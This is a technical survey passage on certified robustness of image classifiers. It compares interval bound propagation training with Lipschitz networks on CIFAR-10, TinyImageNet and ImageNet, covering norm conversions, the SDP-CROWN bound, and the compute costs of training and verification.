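On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the mixed losses lead in certified accuracy because of branch and bound. At 8/255, branch and bound raises MTL-IBP's certified accuracy only from 34.61%, with IBP alone, to 35.44%. For every certified training method in CTBENCH, certified accuracy at this radius is within 0.8 points of accuracy under attack. These networks are easy to verify, but attacks succeed on nearly all the images that aren't certified.

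SortNet's certificates are similarly close to the limit, with a gap of 1.1 points. At 8/255, the families therefore differ mostly in how robust the trained networks are. From 2/255 to 8/255, MTL-IBP loses 24.5 points of clean accuracy and 29.0 points of certified accuracy, while the best SortNet models lose 12.9 and 16.6. SortNet's accuracy is already much lower at 2/255 because its architecture restricts it at every radius, whereas MTL-IBP's restrictions become severe only when the radius forces the boxes to be tight.

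### The proved limits of interval analysis

There is also a theoretical argument against IBP. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that IBP cannot precisely analyse networks that approximate certain functions. Mao, Müller and colleagues describe these as functions with points of non-invertibility, where different inputs near a point give the same output. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that IBP cannot certify enough robustness for any standard ReLU network, even on simple datasets.

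The absolute value is a simple example of such a function, since it decreases below zero and increases above it. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For inputs between −r and r, the true outputs range from 0 to r. IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and r and adds the bounds, which gives a range from 0 to 2r. This range is too wide because IBP bounds the two ReLUs separately, although they are never both active.

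Suppose a classifier assigns x to class 1 if |x| exceeds 1/2. At x = 0 its true radius is 1/2, but IBP certifies only 1/4, because its upper bound on |x| within radius r is 2r, which must stay below 1/2.

But another network can make the same decisions and be much easier to certify. Let it compute

ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(−x − 0.4)

and choose class 1 if the result exceeds 0.1. Its decision boundary is still at |x| = 1/2. IBP's upper bound at x = 0 is now 2(r − 0.4) for any r above 0.4, which stays below 0.1 until r reaches 0.45. Moving the 0.4 closer to 0.5, and lowering the threshold to match, brings the certified radius as close to 1/2 as desired. IBP remains inexact at the turning point, but the network keeps both ReLUs off until just before the boundary.

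Baader and others proved a similar, general result in 2020. According to Mao, Müller and colleagues, it shows that IBP-certifiable ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision. This is consistent with the impossibility result because an approximation may leave a small error. The theorem does not establish how large the network must be or whether gradient descent would find it. Wang and others later characterised how hard such networks are to construct.

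Neither theorem gives a number for CIFAR-10. The impossibility result shows that interval bounds will always fail in some cases, but not how often those cases occur in photographs. It also does not apply to certificates from branch and bound, which can split the input or the ReLUs until the intervals are precise enough. This exception matters less at 8/255 than at 2/255, because at 8/255 IBP alone already certifies nearly everything that branch and bound can.

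The 1/(2d) theorem should be read with similar caution. It assumes a margin certificate and a norm limit on every layer. Zhang and colleagues expect that ordinary networks could avoid this limitation with a more careful bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, though certification would be slower. The theorem's hardest cases are also inputs that differ in a single value, while photographs of different objects usually differ in many pixels, which an average can detect. The poor ℓ∞ results of MaxMin networks on MNIST agree with the theory, but the difficulty of training them could also have contributed.

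## Reading a certificate in the other norm

Lipschitz networks have the best ℓ2 results, and IBP-based training has the best results at small ℓ∞ radii. A certificate in either norm guarantees robustness over a smaller region defined by the other, so the published figures allow a rough comparison of the two families on the same perturbations.

### Boxes inside balls, balls inside boxes

If an image has N colour values and none changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most √(N·ε²) = √N·ε. The ℓ∞ box of radius ε therefore lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius √N·ε, so an ℓ2 certificate at radius r is also an ℓ∞ certificate at radius r/√N.

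In the opposite direction, a change with an ℓ2 length of ε cannot move any single value by more than ε, so the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ box of the same radius. An ℓ∞ certificate at ε is therefore also an ℓ2 certificate at ε. Lee and colleagues give the general rule that the ℓp ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius N^(1/2 − 1/max(p, 2))·ε.

Neither conversion can be improved without knowing more about the network. The corners of the box are √N·ε from the input, and changing only one value reaches a side of the box at distance ε. If ε is at most 1/2, restricting pixel values to the range 0 to 1 doesn't help, because every value can still move by ε in at least one direction.

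| Dataset | N | √N | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2/255 | 110.9/255 (0.43) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 443.4/255 (1.74) |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 1/255 | 110.9/255 (0.43) |

TinyImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 needs the same ℓ2 radius as CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its images have four times as many values, which doubles √N and offsets the halved ℓ∞ radius. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.056.

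#### What the conversion loses

For a linear classifier, dividing the ℓ2 radius by √N gives the exact ℓ∞ radius only if all the weights have the same size. If the gap between two logits is w·x + b, the exact ℓ2 radius is the gap divided by the Euclidean length of w, and the exact ℓ∞ radius is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the ratio of these radii is about 0.8·√N, so the true ℓ∞ radius is about 25% larger than the converted one. If the classifier gives equal weight to a tenth of the input values and ignores the rest, the true radius is more than three times the converted one.

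In the two-input network from the worked example, the weights of the logit difference are 1 and −1, so converting the ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ loses nothing. The ℓ2 certificate of 0.424 becomes 0.424/√2 = 0.3, the exact ℓ∞ radius. It stays at 0.3 with five pairs of layers, where IBP with a merged last layer certifies only 0.019. But the conversion divides the certificate by √N, which is only 1.4 in this network and about 55 for an input with 3,072 values.

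### CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet on equal terms

The largest standard ℓ2 radius for Lipschitz networks, 108/255, is slightly below the 110.9/255 needed to cover the usual small ℓ∞ radii. Any image certified by its margin at 110.9/255 is also certified at 108/255, so certified accuracy at 108/255 is an upper limit on the ℓ∞ certified accuracy that the converted certificate can give.

The Lipschitz rows below are calculated from figures in Hu and colleagues and are not published ℓ∞ results. The IBP and MTL-IBP rows are the ℓ∞ results of Mao and colleagues.

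| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| | LipNeXt, 512M, generated data | 92.7% | at most 55.8% |
| | LipNeXt, 64M | 81.5% | at most 45.9% |
| | AOL | 71.6% | at most 49.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| | LipNeXt, 256M | 45.5% | at most 18.0% |

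The limits are probably close to the true values. If certified accuracy keeps falling at the same rate as between 72/255 and 108/255, the 512M LipNeXt would certify about 54.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 110.9/255, and the TinyImageNet network about 17.4%.

On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt therefore has about the same certified accuracy as plain IBP and is at least 8.6 points behind MTL-IBP, but its clean accuracy is 13.9 points higher than MTL-IBP's. Without the generated training images, the best LipNeXt certified accuracy at this radius is 18.5 points below MTL-IBP's, and the lead in clean accuracy shrinks to 2.7 points.

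Generated data does not complicate the comparison on TinyImageNet. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is slightly below plain IBP's and almost ten points below MTL-IBP's, but its clean accuracy is 9.5 points higher than MTL-IBP's. Newer IBP-based methods have almost closed this gap in clean accuracy. De Palma's distillation method, CC-Dist, reaches 43.78% clean and 27.88% certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues raised both of MTL-IBP's figures by about two points by retuning it.

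This is a hard test for the Lipschitz networks because they were trained for ℓ2 balls, and the conversion requires them to be robust to every perturbation in a ball containing the box and far larger than it. It is therefore surprising that they match IBP.

The comparison also requires both papers to measure radii on the same scale. Mao and colleagues normalise CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images by the dataset's mean and standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about a quarter of the brightness range, so a radius applied after normalisation would allow only about a quarter as much change in pixel values as the same radius applied before it. Both papers give their radii as fractions of 255, which normally refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. The scales therefore probably match, but Hu and colleagues do not state how they scale their inputs.

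#### Where the conversion stops being useful

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest that Hu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10. If the certified accuracy of the 512M LipNeXt continued to fall linearly with radius, it would reach zero at an ℓ2 radius of about 265/255, equivalent to 4.8/255 in ℓ∞. A network trained for larger radii would do better, but it would have to resist far larger ℓ2 perturbations than current networks do. SortNet needs no conversion because it is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

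Converting IBP-based results to ℓ2 works even less well. To cover an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a network would need an ℓ∞ certificate at 36/255. That is 4.5 times the largest usual radius on CIFAR-10, 8/255, where certified accuracy in the IBP family is already down to about 35%. In a more extreme case from Mao and colleagues, the box enclosing an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, a common radius in work on randomized smoothing, contains every possible image, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label could be certified.

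They add that effective deterministic methods for other norms are lacking even on MNIST. This fairly describes methods that propagate boxes, but it is too pessimistic about certification in general, given the ℓ2 results of Lipschitz networks on datasets up to ImageNet.

### How bound propagation loses the ball

Verifiers that use linear bounds, such as CROWN and its successors, can minimise the final linear function over the input ball itself rather than over a box around it. They still lose accuracy in the hidden layers, because they choose the lines around each ReLU to be valid on a box. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can loosen the bound by a factor of up to √n in a layer with n neurons, and gives a way to recover that factor.

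Suppose the inputs z₁ to zₙ of n ReLUs lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero, and we need a lower bound on minus the sum of the ReLUs. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

−Σ ReLU(zᵢ) = −½·Σ zᵢ − ½·Σ |zᵢ|.

The verifier can keep the first term, which is already linear, but has to replace the second with a constant. In the box, every |zᵢ| can equal ρ at once, so the constant is −n·ρ/2. In the ball, the sum of the |zᵢ| is largest when each equals ρ/√n. That sum is √n·ρ, so the constant is −√n·ρ/2. For 1,024 neurons, the constant is −512ρ in the box and −16ρ in the ball.

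#### The SDP-CROWN bound

For a ball with centre ẑ, output weights c and any choice of slopes g, Chiu and colleagues prove that

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½·( λ·(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ),

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λ·ẑᵢ, gᵢ + λ·ẑᵢ, 0) and λ can be any positive number.

They derive this from a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. A shorter argument leads to the same formula:

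1. Inside the ball, (λ/2)·(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z can only lower the value.
2. The result is a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron, and each term is a simple quadratic on either side of zero.
3. Minimising each term and adding up the minima gives the constant in the formula.

SDP-CROWN takes the slopes from ordinary bound propagation and replaces only the constant. It adds one number per layer, λ, and optimises it together with the slopes. A full SDP needs about n² numbers per layer, and the time to solve it grows roughly with the cube of the network's size. For a single layer with a ball centred on zero, the best λ gives the exact constant. For other centres or more layers, Chiu and colleagues have only experiments to rely on.

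SDP-CROWN still needs a ball for every hidden layer. It gets each radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norms of all the layers so far, as BCP does. It is therefore partly a Lipschitz method, and large spectral norms would make its balls too big to be useful.

#### Three bounds on one function

Chiu and colleagues include a small network that computes −|x₁ − x₂| for positive inputs. It feeds x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ into two ReLUs and negates the sum of their outputs. Its lowest output over the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1) is −√2, or about −1.41.

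- **Lipschitz product.** The three layers have spectral norms of 1, 2 and √2. The output at (1, 1) is 0, so the bound is −2.83.
- **Bound propagation.** Each ReLU input lies between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1. The sloped parts cancel, and the constants leave −2.
- **SDP-CROWN.** The two ReLU inputs lie in a ball of radius 2, so the constant is −√2·2/2. The bound is −1.41, which is exact.

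The product bound misses the cancellation between layers, and bound propagation misses the shape of the ball. SDP-CROWN uses both here.

### The same weights under different proofs

Chiu and colleagues compared the competing methods on nine ReLU networks, three for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they trained one network with ordinary cross-entropy, then trained a second from scratch to match the first one's outputs, with a penalty on its spectral norms to make it 1-Lipschitz. They ran the comparison only on the second network, so the differences within each row of the results come from the proofs alone.

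LipSDP, a competing method that Fazlyab and others proposed in 2019, replaces the product bound with a tighter estimate of the global Lipschitz constant. It uses the fact that when a ReLU's input changes by some amount, its output changes by between zero and that amount.

The earlier ReLU network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how this helps, since its product bound of 2 is twice its true constant. If x changes by Δ and the two ReLU outputs change by a and b, then

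Δ² − (a + b)² = (Δ − a + b)² + 2a·(Δ − a) + 2b·(−Δ − b).

The square can't be negative, and neither can the other two terms, because a lies between 0 and Δ and b lies between 0 and −Δ. The output therefore never changes by more than the input, which proves a Lipschitz constant of 1. LipSDP searches for the best identity of this kind by solving an SDP. To save time, it can divide a network into two-layer pieces and multiply their constants.

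The table gives certified accuracy on the first 200 test images, so half a percentage point is one image. The LipSDP column shows the better of its two settings, and "none" means LipSDP took too long. α-CROWN is bound propagation with optimised slopes. The branch-and-bound column shows the best of three verifiers built on α-CROWN: β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

| Network | Neurons | ℓ2 radius | Correct under attack | Lipschitz product | LipSDP | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | SDP-CROWN |
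|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 29% | 30.5% | 1.5% | 41% | 32.5% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 0% | 19.5% | 81.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 77% | none | 0% | 0% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 39% | 39% | 7.5% | 20% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 33% | none | 0% | 3% | 49.5% |
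| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 36% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5% | 33% | 33.5% | 6% | 18% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 22.5% | 31.5% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% | none | 2.5% | 6% | 63.5% |

On every convolutional network, the plain Lipschitz product certified more images than bound propagation, even when the latter used branch and bound. Computing the Lipschitz constant took at most 1.2 seconds and was done once per network, while the branch-and-bound verifiers averaged between 63 and 309 seconds per image. These verifiers do worst on the large networks, where many ReLUs can switch within the ball.

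LipSDP took 19 seconds to 1.9 hours per network and never gained more than two points over the product. Training had already lowered the product, which may have left little slack for LipSDP to remove. SDP-CROWN also uses local information about which neurons are on or off, and on CIFAR-10 it certified 6 to 16.5 points more than the product. It took 9 to 73 seconds per image on those networks and up to 88 seconds on the larger MNIST network.

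The MLP is an exception, because all three branch-and-bound verifiers beat SDP-CROWN on it. A full SDP relaxation called BM-Full certified 53% of the images there, one point below the upper bound from the attack. BM-Full took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

#### Weak proofs and weak networks

The MLP's certified accuracy ranged from 1.5% to 53% depending on the verifier, even though its weights were unchanged. For CNN-B, α-CROWN certified none of the images, while SDP-CROWN certified almost half. Low certified accuracy from a box-based verifier in ℓ2 is therefore very weak evidence that a network isn't robust. Accuracy under attack can provide stronger evidence, as it did against the IBP network that Lee and colleagues trained for ℓ2.

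Better proofs can also improve results only so much. The six CIFAR-10 networks have clean accuracies between 51% and 74%, and SDP-CROWN's best certified accuracy on them is 63.5% at a radius of 8/255. The 64M LipNeXt reaches 71.2% at 36/255 using only a margin and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its architecture and training improve certified accuracy more than a compute-heavy verifier does for an ordinary ReLU network.

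LipNeXt's converted ℓ∞ figures likewise reflect the limits of a proof. Hu and colleagues report no ℓ∞ attacks, so the 512M network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be well above 55.8%. At an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, a small BRONet's accuracy under attack is 22 points above its certified accuracy, which suggests that true robustness can exceed what is certified. A verifier that worked directly on the ℓ∞ box might recover part of such a gap, since it would not have to rule out adversarial examples in the rest of the ℓ2 ball.

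## What training and certification cost

Certified robustness uses computing time in four ways. Each training step takes longer than an ordinary one, and training runs for many epochs (passes through the training set), partly because the perturbation radius has to grow slowly. Researchers also train many networks to find good settings, and after training, every input needs its own certificate. A method can need little time for one of these and a lot for another. MTL-IBP, for example, trains in hours, but certifying its predictions on a single test set can take days.

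### One training step

#### IBP and attacks

An ordinary training step runs a batch of images forward through the network and then runs backward to get the gradients. Mao and colleagues call the time for this T and express the cost of other methods in terms of it:

| Training | Time for one step |
|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | (M + 1)·T |
| IBP | 2·T |
| CROWN-IBP | 4·T |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)·T |
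| TAPS | 2·t + K·(M + 1)·(T − t) |

M is the number of attack steps (including restarts), K is the number of classes, and t is the part of T spent in the layers that TAPS covers with IBP.

IBP takes about twice as long as ordinary training because each layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|. A program that tracked lower and upper bounds directly would need four multiplications, because positive and negative weights act on opposite ends of each interval.

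TAPS can be far slower because it attacks each class separately. If the attacked layers account for a tenth of T, one training step with ten classes and 24 attack steps takes 1.8·T + 10 · 25 · 0.1·T = 26.8·T.

These counts exaggerate how much time attacks add. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues attack with eight steps and three restarts, so M is 24 and adversarial training should take 12.5 times as long as IBP, but it took only 2.3 times as long. In timings published with MTL-IBP in 2023 and measured on an Nvidia Titan V, CC-IBP trained in 2.6 hours without an attack, 3.0 hours with a one-step attack and 4.9 hours with an eight-step attack. The first step added 15%, whereas the formula for MTL-IBP, which does the same work as CC-IBP, predicts 50%. One likely reason is that an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights.

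#### Lipschitz layers

A global Lipschitz bound depends on the weights and not on the images, so computing it takes the same work for any batch size. For a fully connected layer, one iteration of the power method takes about as much work as passing two more images through the layer.

Bounds that depend on the image take more computation. BCP uses the same spectral norms for the whole batch but needs a separate box and worst-case search for each image. Even so, Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that BCP trained more than 12 times as fast as CAP, which reached similar certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

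Making a matrix orthogonal takes more computation than estimating its norm because it involves operations on whole matrices. LipNeXt limits this computation with direct updates. Hu and colleagues say each update adds at most five matrix multiplications. For a matrix of width 4,096, five multiplications take as much computation as passing 20,480 vectors through the layer. A batch of 256 images with 256 positions each contains 65,536 vectors, so the update adds less than a third of the computation of one forward pass through that layer.

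The number format also affects training speed and memory use. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that current GPUs process quickly. LiResNet's power method sometimes overflowed in that format on ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32 bits. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which, according to Hu and colleagues, use about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic.

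### Whole training runs

The first IBP recipe took hundreds of epochs to raise the perturbation radius to its final value. Better initialisation and regularisation have shortened this phase, but it still takes up half of training on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues raise the radius over 80 of 160 epochs for the test at 2/255 and over 120 of 240 for the test at 8/255. On MNIST, they raise it over 20 of 70 epochs.

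The table below gives their measured times, converted to hours. The networks for 8/255 ran on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti and the others on an Nvidia L4, so the times can be compared within a column but not between the two CIFAR-10 radii.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certification | CIFAR-10, 8/255: training | CIFAR-10, 8/255: certification | TinyImageNet, 1/255: training |
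|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 7.8 | none | 17.8 | none | 28 |
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 53 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 56 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 44 | 11.4 | 18 | 31 |
| MTL-IBP | 10.0 | 75 | 6.1 | 16 | 42 |
| TAPS | 31 | 31 | 9.2 | 11 | 78 |
| STAPS | 12.5 | 83 | 27.5 | 12 | 92 |

The training times are approximate. At 2/255, SABR finished sooner than adversarial training, even though it runs both an attack and IBP. Still, plain IBP is clearly the fastest to train, and MTL-IBP takes two to three times as long. At 8/255, MTL-IBP needs only a one-step attack, so it trains in about a third of the time of adversarial training.

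#### SortNet

Zhang and colleagues describe certified training with SortNet as "free", because a SortNet costs about as much to train as a standard network. They also report that it beat the previous best result on ImageNet64 with 22 times less training time. The MTL-IBP timings from 2023 include SortNet's published totals:

| Dataset | SortNet | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.4 hours | 0.7 hours |
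| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11 hours | 4.9 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43 hours | 18 hours |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 183 hours | 98 hours |

SortNet took about twice as long to train as MTL-IBP on the three larger datasets. The hardware differed, so this ratio is rough, but it doesn't suggest that Lipschitz networks are faster to train in the ℓ∞ norm. The 22-fold saving was relative to an older, much slower bound-propagation method.

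#### ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm

Hu and colleagues timed three Lipschitz networks on ImageNet using a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs:

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The largest network trained on two such machines, and its time is given as the equivalent on one. The smaller LipNeXt has about twelve times as many parameters as BRONet but takes 15% less time per epoch. Doubling LipNeXt's size doubled that time and raised certified accuracy by about one point. At 17.8 minutes per epoch, 100 epochs take about 30 hours on the eight GPUs, or 237 GPU-hours.

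No one has published times for IBP-based training on full-size ImageNet images that can be compared with these. On the 64×64 version, MTL-IBP took 98 hours to train for 80 epochs on a single Titan V, an older and much slower GPU than the H100.

### The search for good settings

A published result usually comes from the best of many trained networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the CTBENCH search needed up to 250 training runs for a single benchmark. One MTL-IBP run on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes ten hours, so 250 such runs would take more than three months on one L4 GPU.

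In their own search, Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks per method and benchmark, each on one H100. They then ran branch and bound on a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the time for the whole search, the average verification time for one image, and the resulting time to verify one network on all 10,000 test images.

| Benchmark | Method | Search | Verification per image | Verification per network |
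|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 96 hours | 7.4 seconds | 21 hours |
| | CROWN-IBP | 318 hours | 27.1 seconds | 75 hours |
| | SABR | 227 hours | 52.0 seconds | 145 hours |
| | MTL-IBP | 237 hours | 47.4 seconds | 132 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 159 hours | 13.7 seconds | 38 hours |
| | CROWN-IBP | 457 hours | 9.1 seconds | 25 hours |
| | SABR | 297 hours | 15.5 seconds | 43 hours |
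| | MTL-IBP | 340 hours | 11.7 seconds | 33 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 758 hours | 16.3 seconds | 45 hours |
| | CROWN-IBP | 1,568 hours | 15.1 seconds | 42 hours |
| | SABR | 1,495 hours | 45.7 seconds | 127 hours |
| | MTL-IBP | 1,577 hours | 37.4 seconds | 104 hours |

For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training and screening a network took about 47 minutes, while verifying one with branch and bound took more than five days. Verifying all 300 candidates would have taken about four and a half years on one GPU. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and kept only one from each group of near-identical top candidates.

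This shortcut can miss good networks. Among the MTL-IBP finalists at 2/255, the rank correlation between the quick score and the final certified accuracy was only 0.33, where 1 means identical rankings. At 8/255 it was 0.98, because branch and bound adds little there.

One pass over the test set gives a Lipschitz network's final certified accuracy along with its clean accuracy, so a search over candidate networks doesn't need a substitute score. Almost all of the search's compute goes to training.

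#### Shorter time limits

Verifying the ten MTL-IBP finalists for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. For SABR, the times were 1,585 and 227 hours. The shorter limit therefore reduced verification time by factors of 6.3 and 7.0, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction as more than tenfold.

They report that the shorter limit preserved the final Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both clean and certified accuracy. In their appendix, they say only that 100 seconds recovered most of the front. Certified accuracy still rises somewhat with a longer limit, so a short limit is better for choosing between networks than for reporting a record. On TinyImageNet they needed a 250-second limit, which saved only about half the time.

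A shorter time limit loses few certificates because much of the time goes to images that never get one. In CTBENCH, the attacks and the verifier both failed on 328 images for the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 1,000 seconds each, those images would take 91 hours, but the whole certification took 75, so some must have stopped early. The undecided images still probably account for most of the total time. A faster GPU does not shorten a run that ends at the time limit, although it may let the verifier decide more images before then.

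A second verifier hardly increases the number of certified images either. Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound programs, MN-BaB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10. Only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255, and nine at 8/255, got a certificate from one program but not the other.

### Certifying one input

A margin certificate needs one forward pass per image, because the Lipschitz bound is the same for every image and is computed in advance. The pass gives a certified radius, which shows whether the image is certified at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Branch and bound checks only one radius per run, chosen in advance. Finding the largest certifiable radius between 0 and 8/255, to the nearest 1/255, takes about three runs with binary search, and each run may reach the time limit. IBP also tests one radius at a time, but each test is fast.

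Memory also limits branch and bound. The verifier processes subproblems in batches, and Kaulen and colleagues used the largest batch that fit on an H100, which was 1,024 subproblems for the standard network on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on TinyImageNet.

Randomized smoothing falls between these extremes. According to Hu and colleagues, it needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, which is why most published tests of it use at most 1,000 images.

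### Stopping after a single pass

IBP-based networks can also have fast certificates if the user runs only IBP and skips branch and bound. What this costs in accuracy depends on the training. Mao and colleagues certified the same six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in three ways:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
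| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Certifying with IBP alone exactly reverses the ranking that branch and bound gives. Without branch and bound, plain IBP training loses only 1.8 points of certified accuracy, and the full certification that recovers those points took 36 hours. MTL-IBP loses almost all of its certified accuracy when branch and bound is left out.

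Full CROWN is a useful compromise between CROWN-IBP and branch and bound. With IBP, it certified 51.35% of the images for the MTL-IBP network published in 2023, which has 80.11% clean accuracy. The IBP-trained network, certified with IBP alone, has about three points more certified accuracy but almost 13 points less clean accuracy.

At larger radii, where the boxes are already tight, certifying with IBP alone lowers certified accuracy by only about one percentage point. For the 2023 MTL-IBP network for MNIST at radius 0.3, the drop was 1.2 points.

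Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers working on IBP-based training should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. They add that the current approach could restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters. Their argument is strongest at small radii, where branch and bound helps most.

### Certificates for live predictions

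Researchers can let a verifier run for days on a benchmark's fixed test set, but a deployed classifier keeps receiving new inputs, and a certificate is useful only if it arrives before someone acts on the prediction. A deployed system also has no labels, so it has to try to certify every prediction, including the wrong ones, which researchers can skip on a benchmark because misclassified images cannot count toward certified accuracy.

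Margin certificates add almost no time to a prediction, so the system can attach a radius to each answer and pass those with a small radius to a person. IBP certificates are also fast enough for this, at roughly three times the computation of an uncertified prediction, but they are useful only if training made the interval bounds tight.

Branch and bound is too slow for most live uses. MTL-IBP's certification averaged 27 seconds per image in CTBENCH, and at that rate one L4 could handle about 3,200 small images a day. Hard inputs take longer than the average and can run until the time limit without producing an answer. Branch and bound may be acceptable for checking a few important decisions afterward, but not for a camera that produces many images per second.

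When certification is limited to one pass, SortNet leads on CIFAR-10 even at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. SortNet with a small IBP head certifies 56.94% of the images, compared with 54.22% for the IBP-trained network.

An operator could still deploy an MTL-IBP network for its higher clean accuracy and run branch and bound only on a test set. If live inputs resemble the test images, about 64% of them will be both correctly classified and provably robust at 2/255, but the operator won't know which ones.

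## How tuning, extra data and rounding affect the published figures

A method can rank higher in a table because its developers searched longer for good settings or trained on more images. The certificates also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

### Retuning the IBP family

Kaulen and colleagues gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP equal tuning budgets and compared their whole trade-off curves between clean and certified accuracy instead of single networks. For each method and benchmark, an automated search trained 300 networks in three runs of 100. After each network, the search updated a statistical model that predicts both accuracies from the training settings, then chose the settings most likely to improve the curve for the next network. For MTL-IBP, it varied 14 settings at once, including the optimiser, the training radius, the attack strength and the IBP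 weight α. All networks in the main comparison had the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

The next table pairs each published result with a retuned network that Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier paper | Retuned match | CTBENCH | Retuned match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
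| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
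| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
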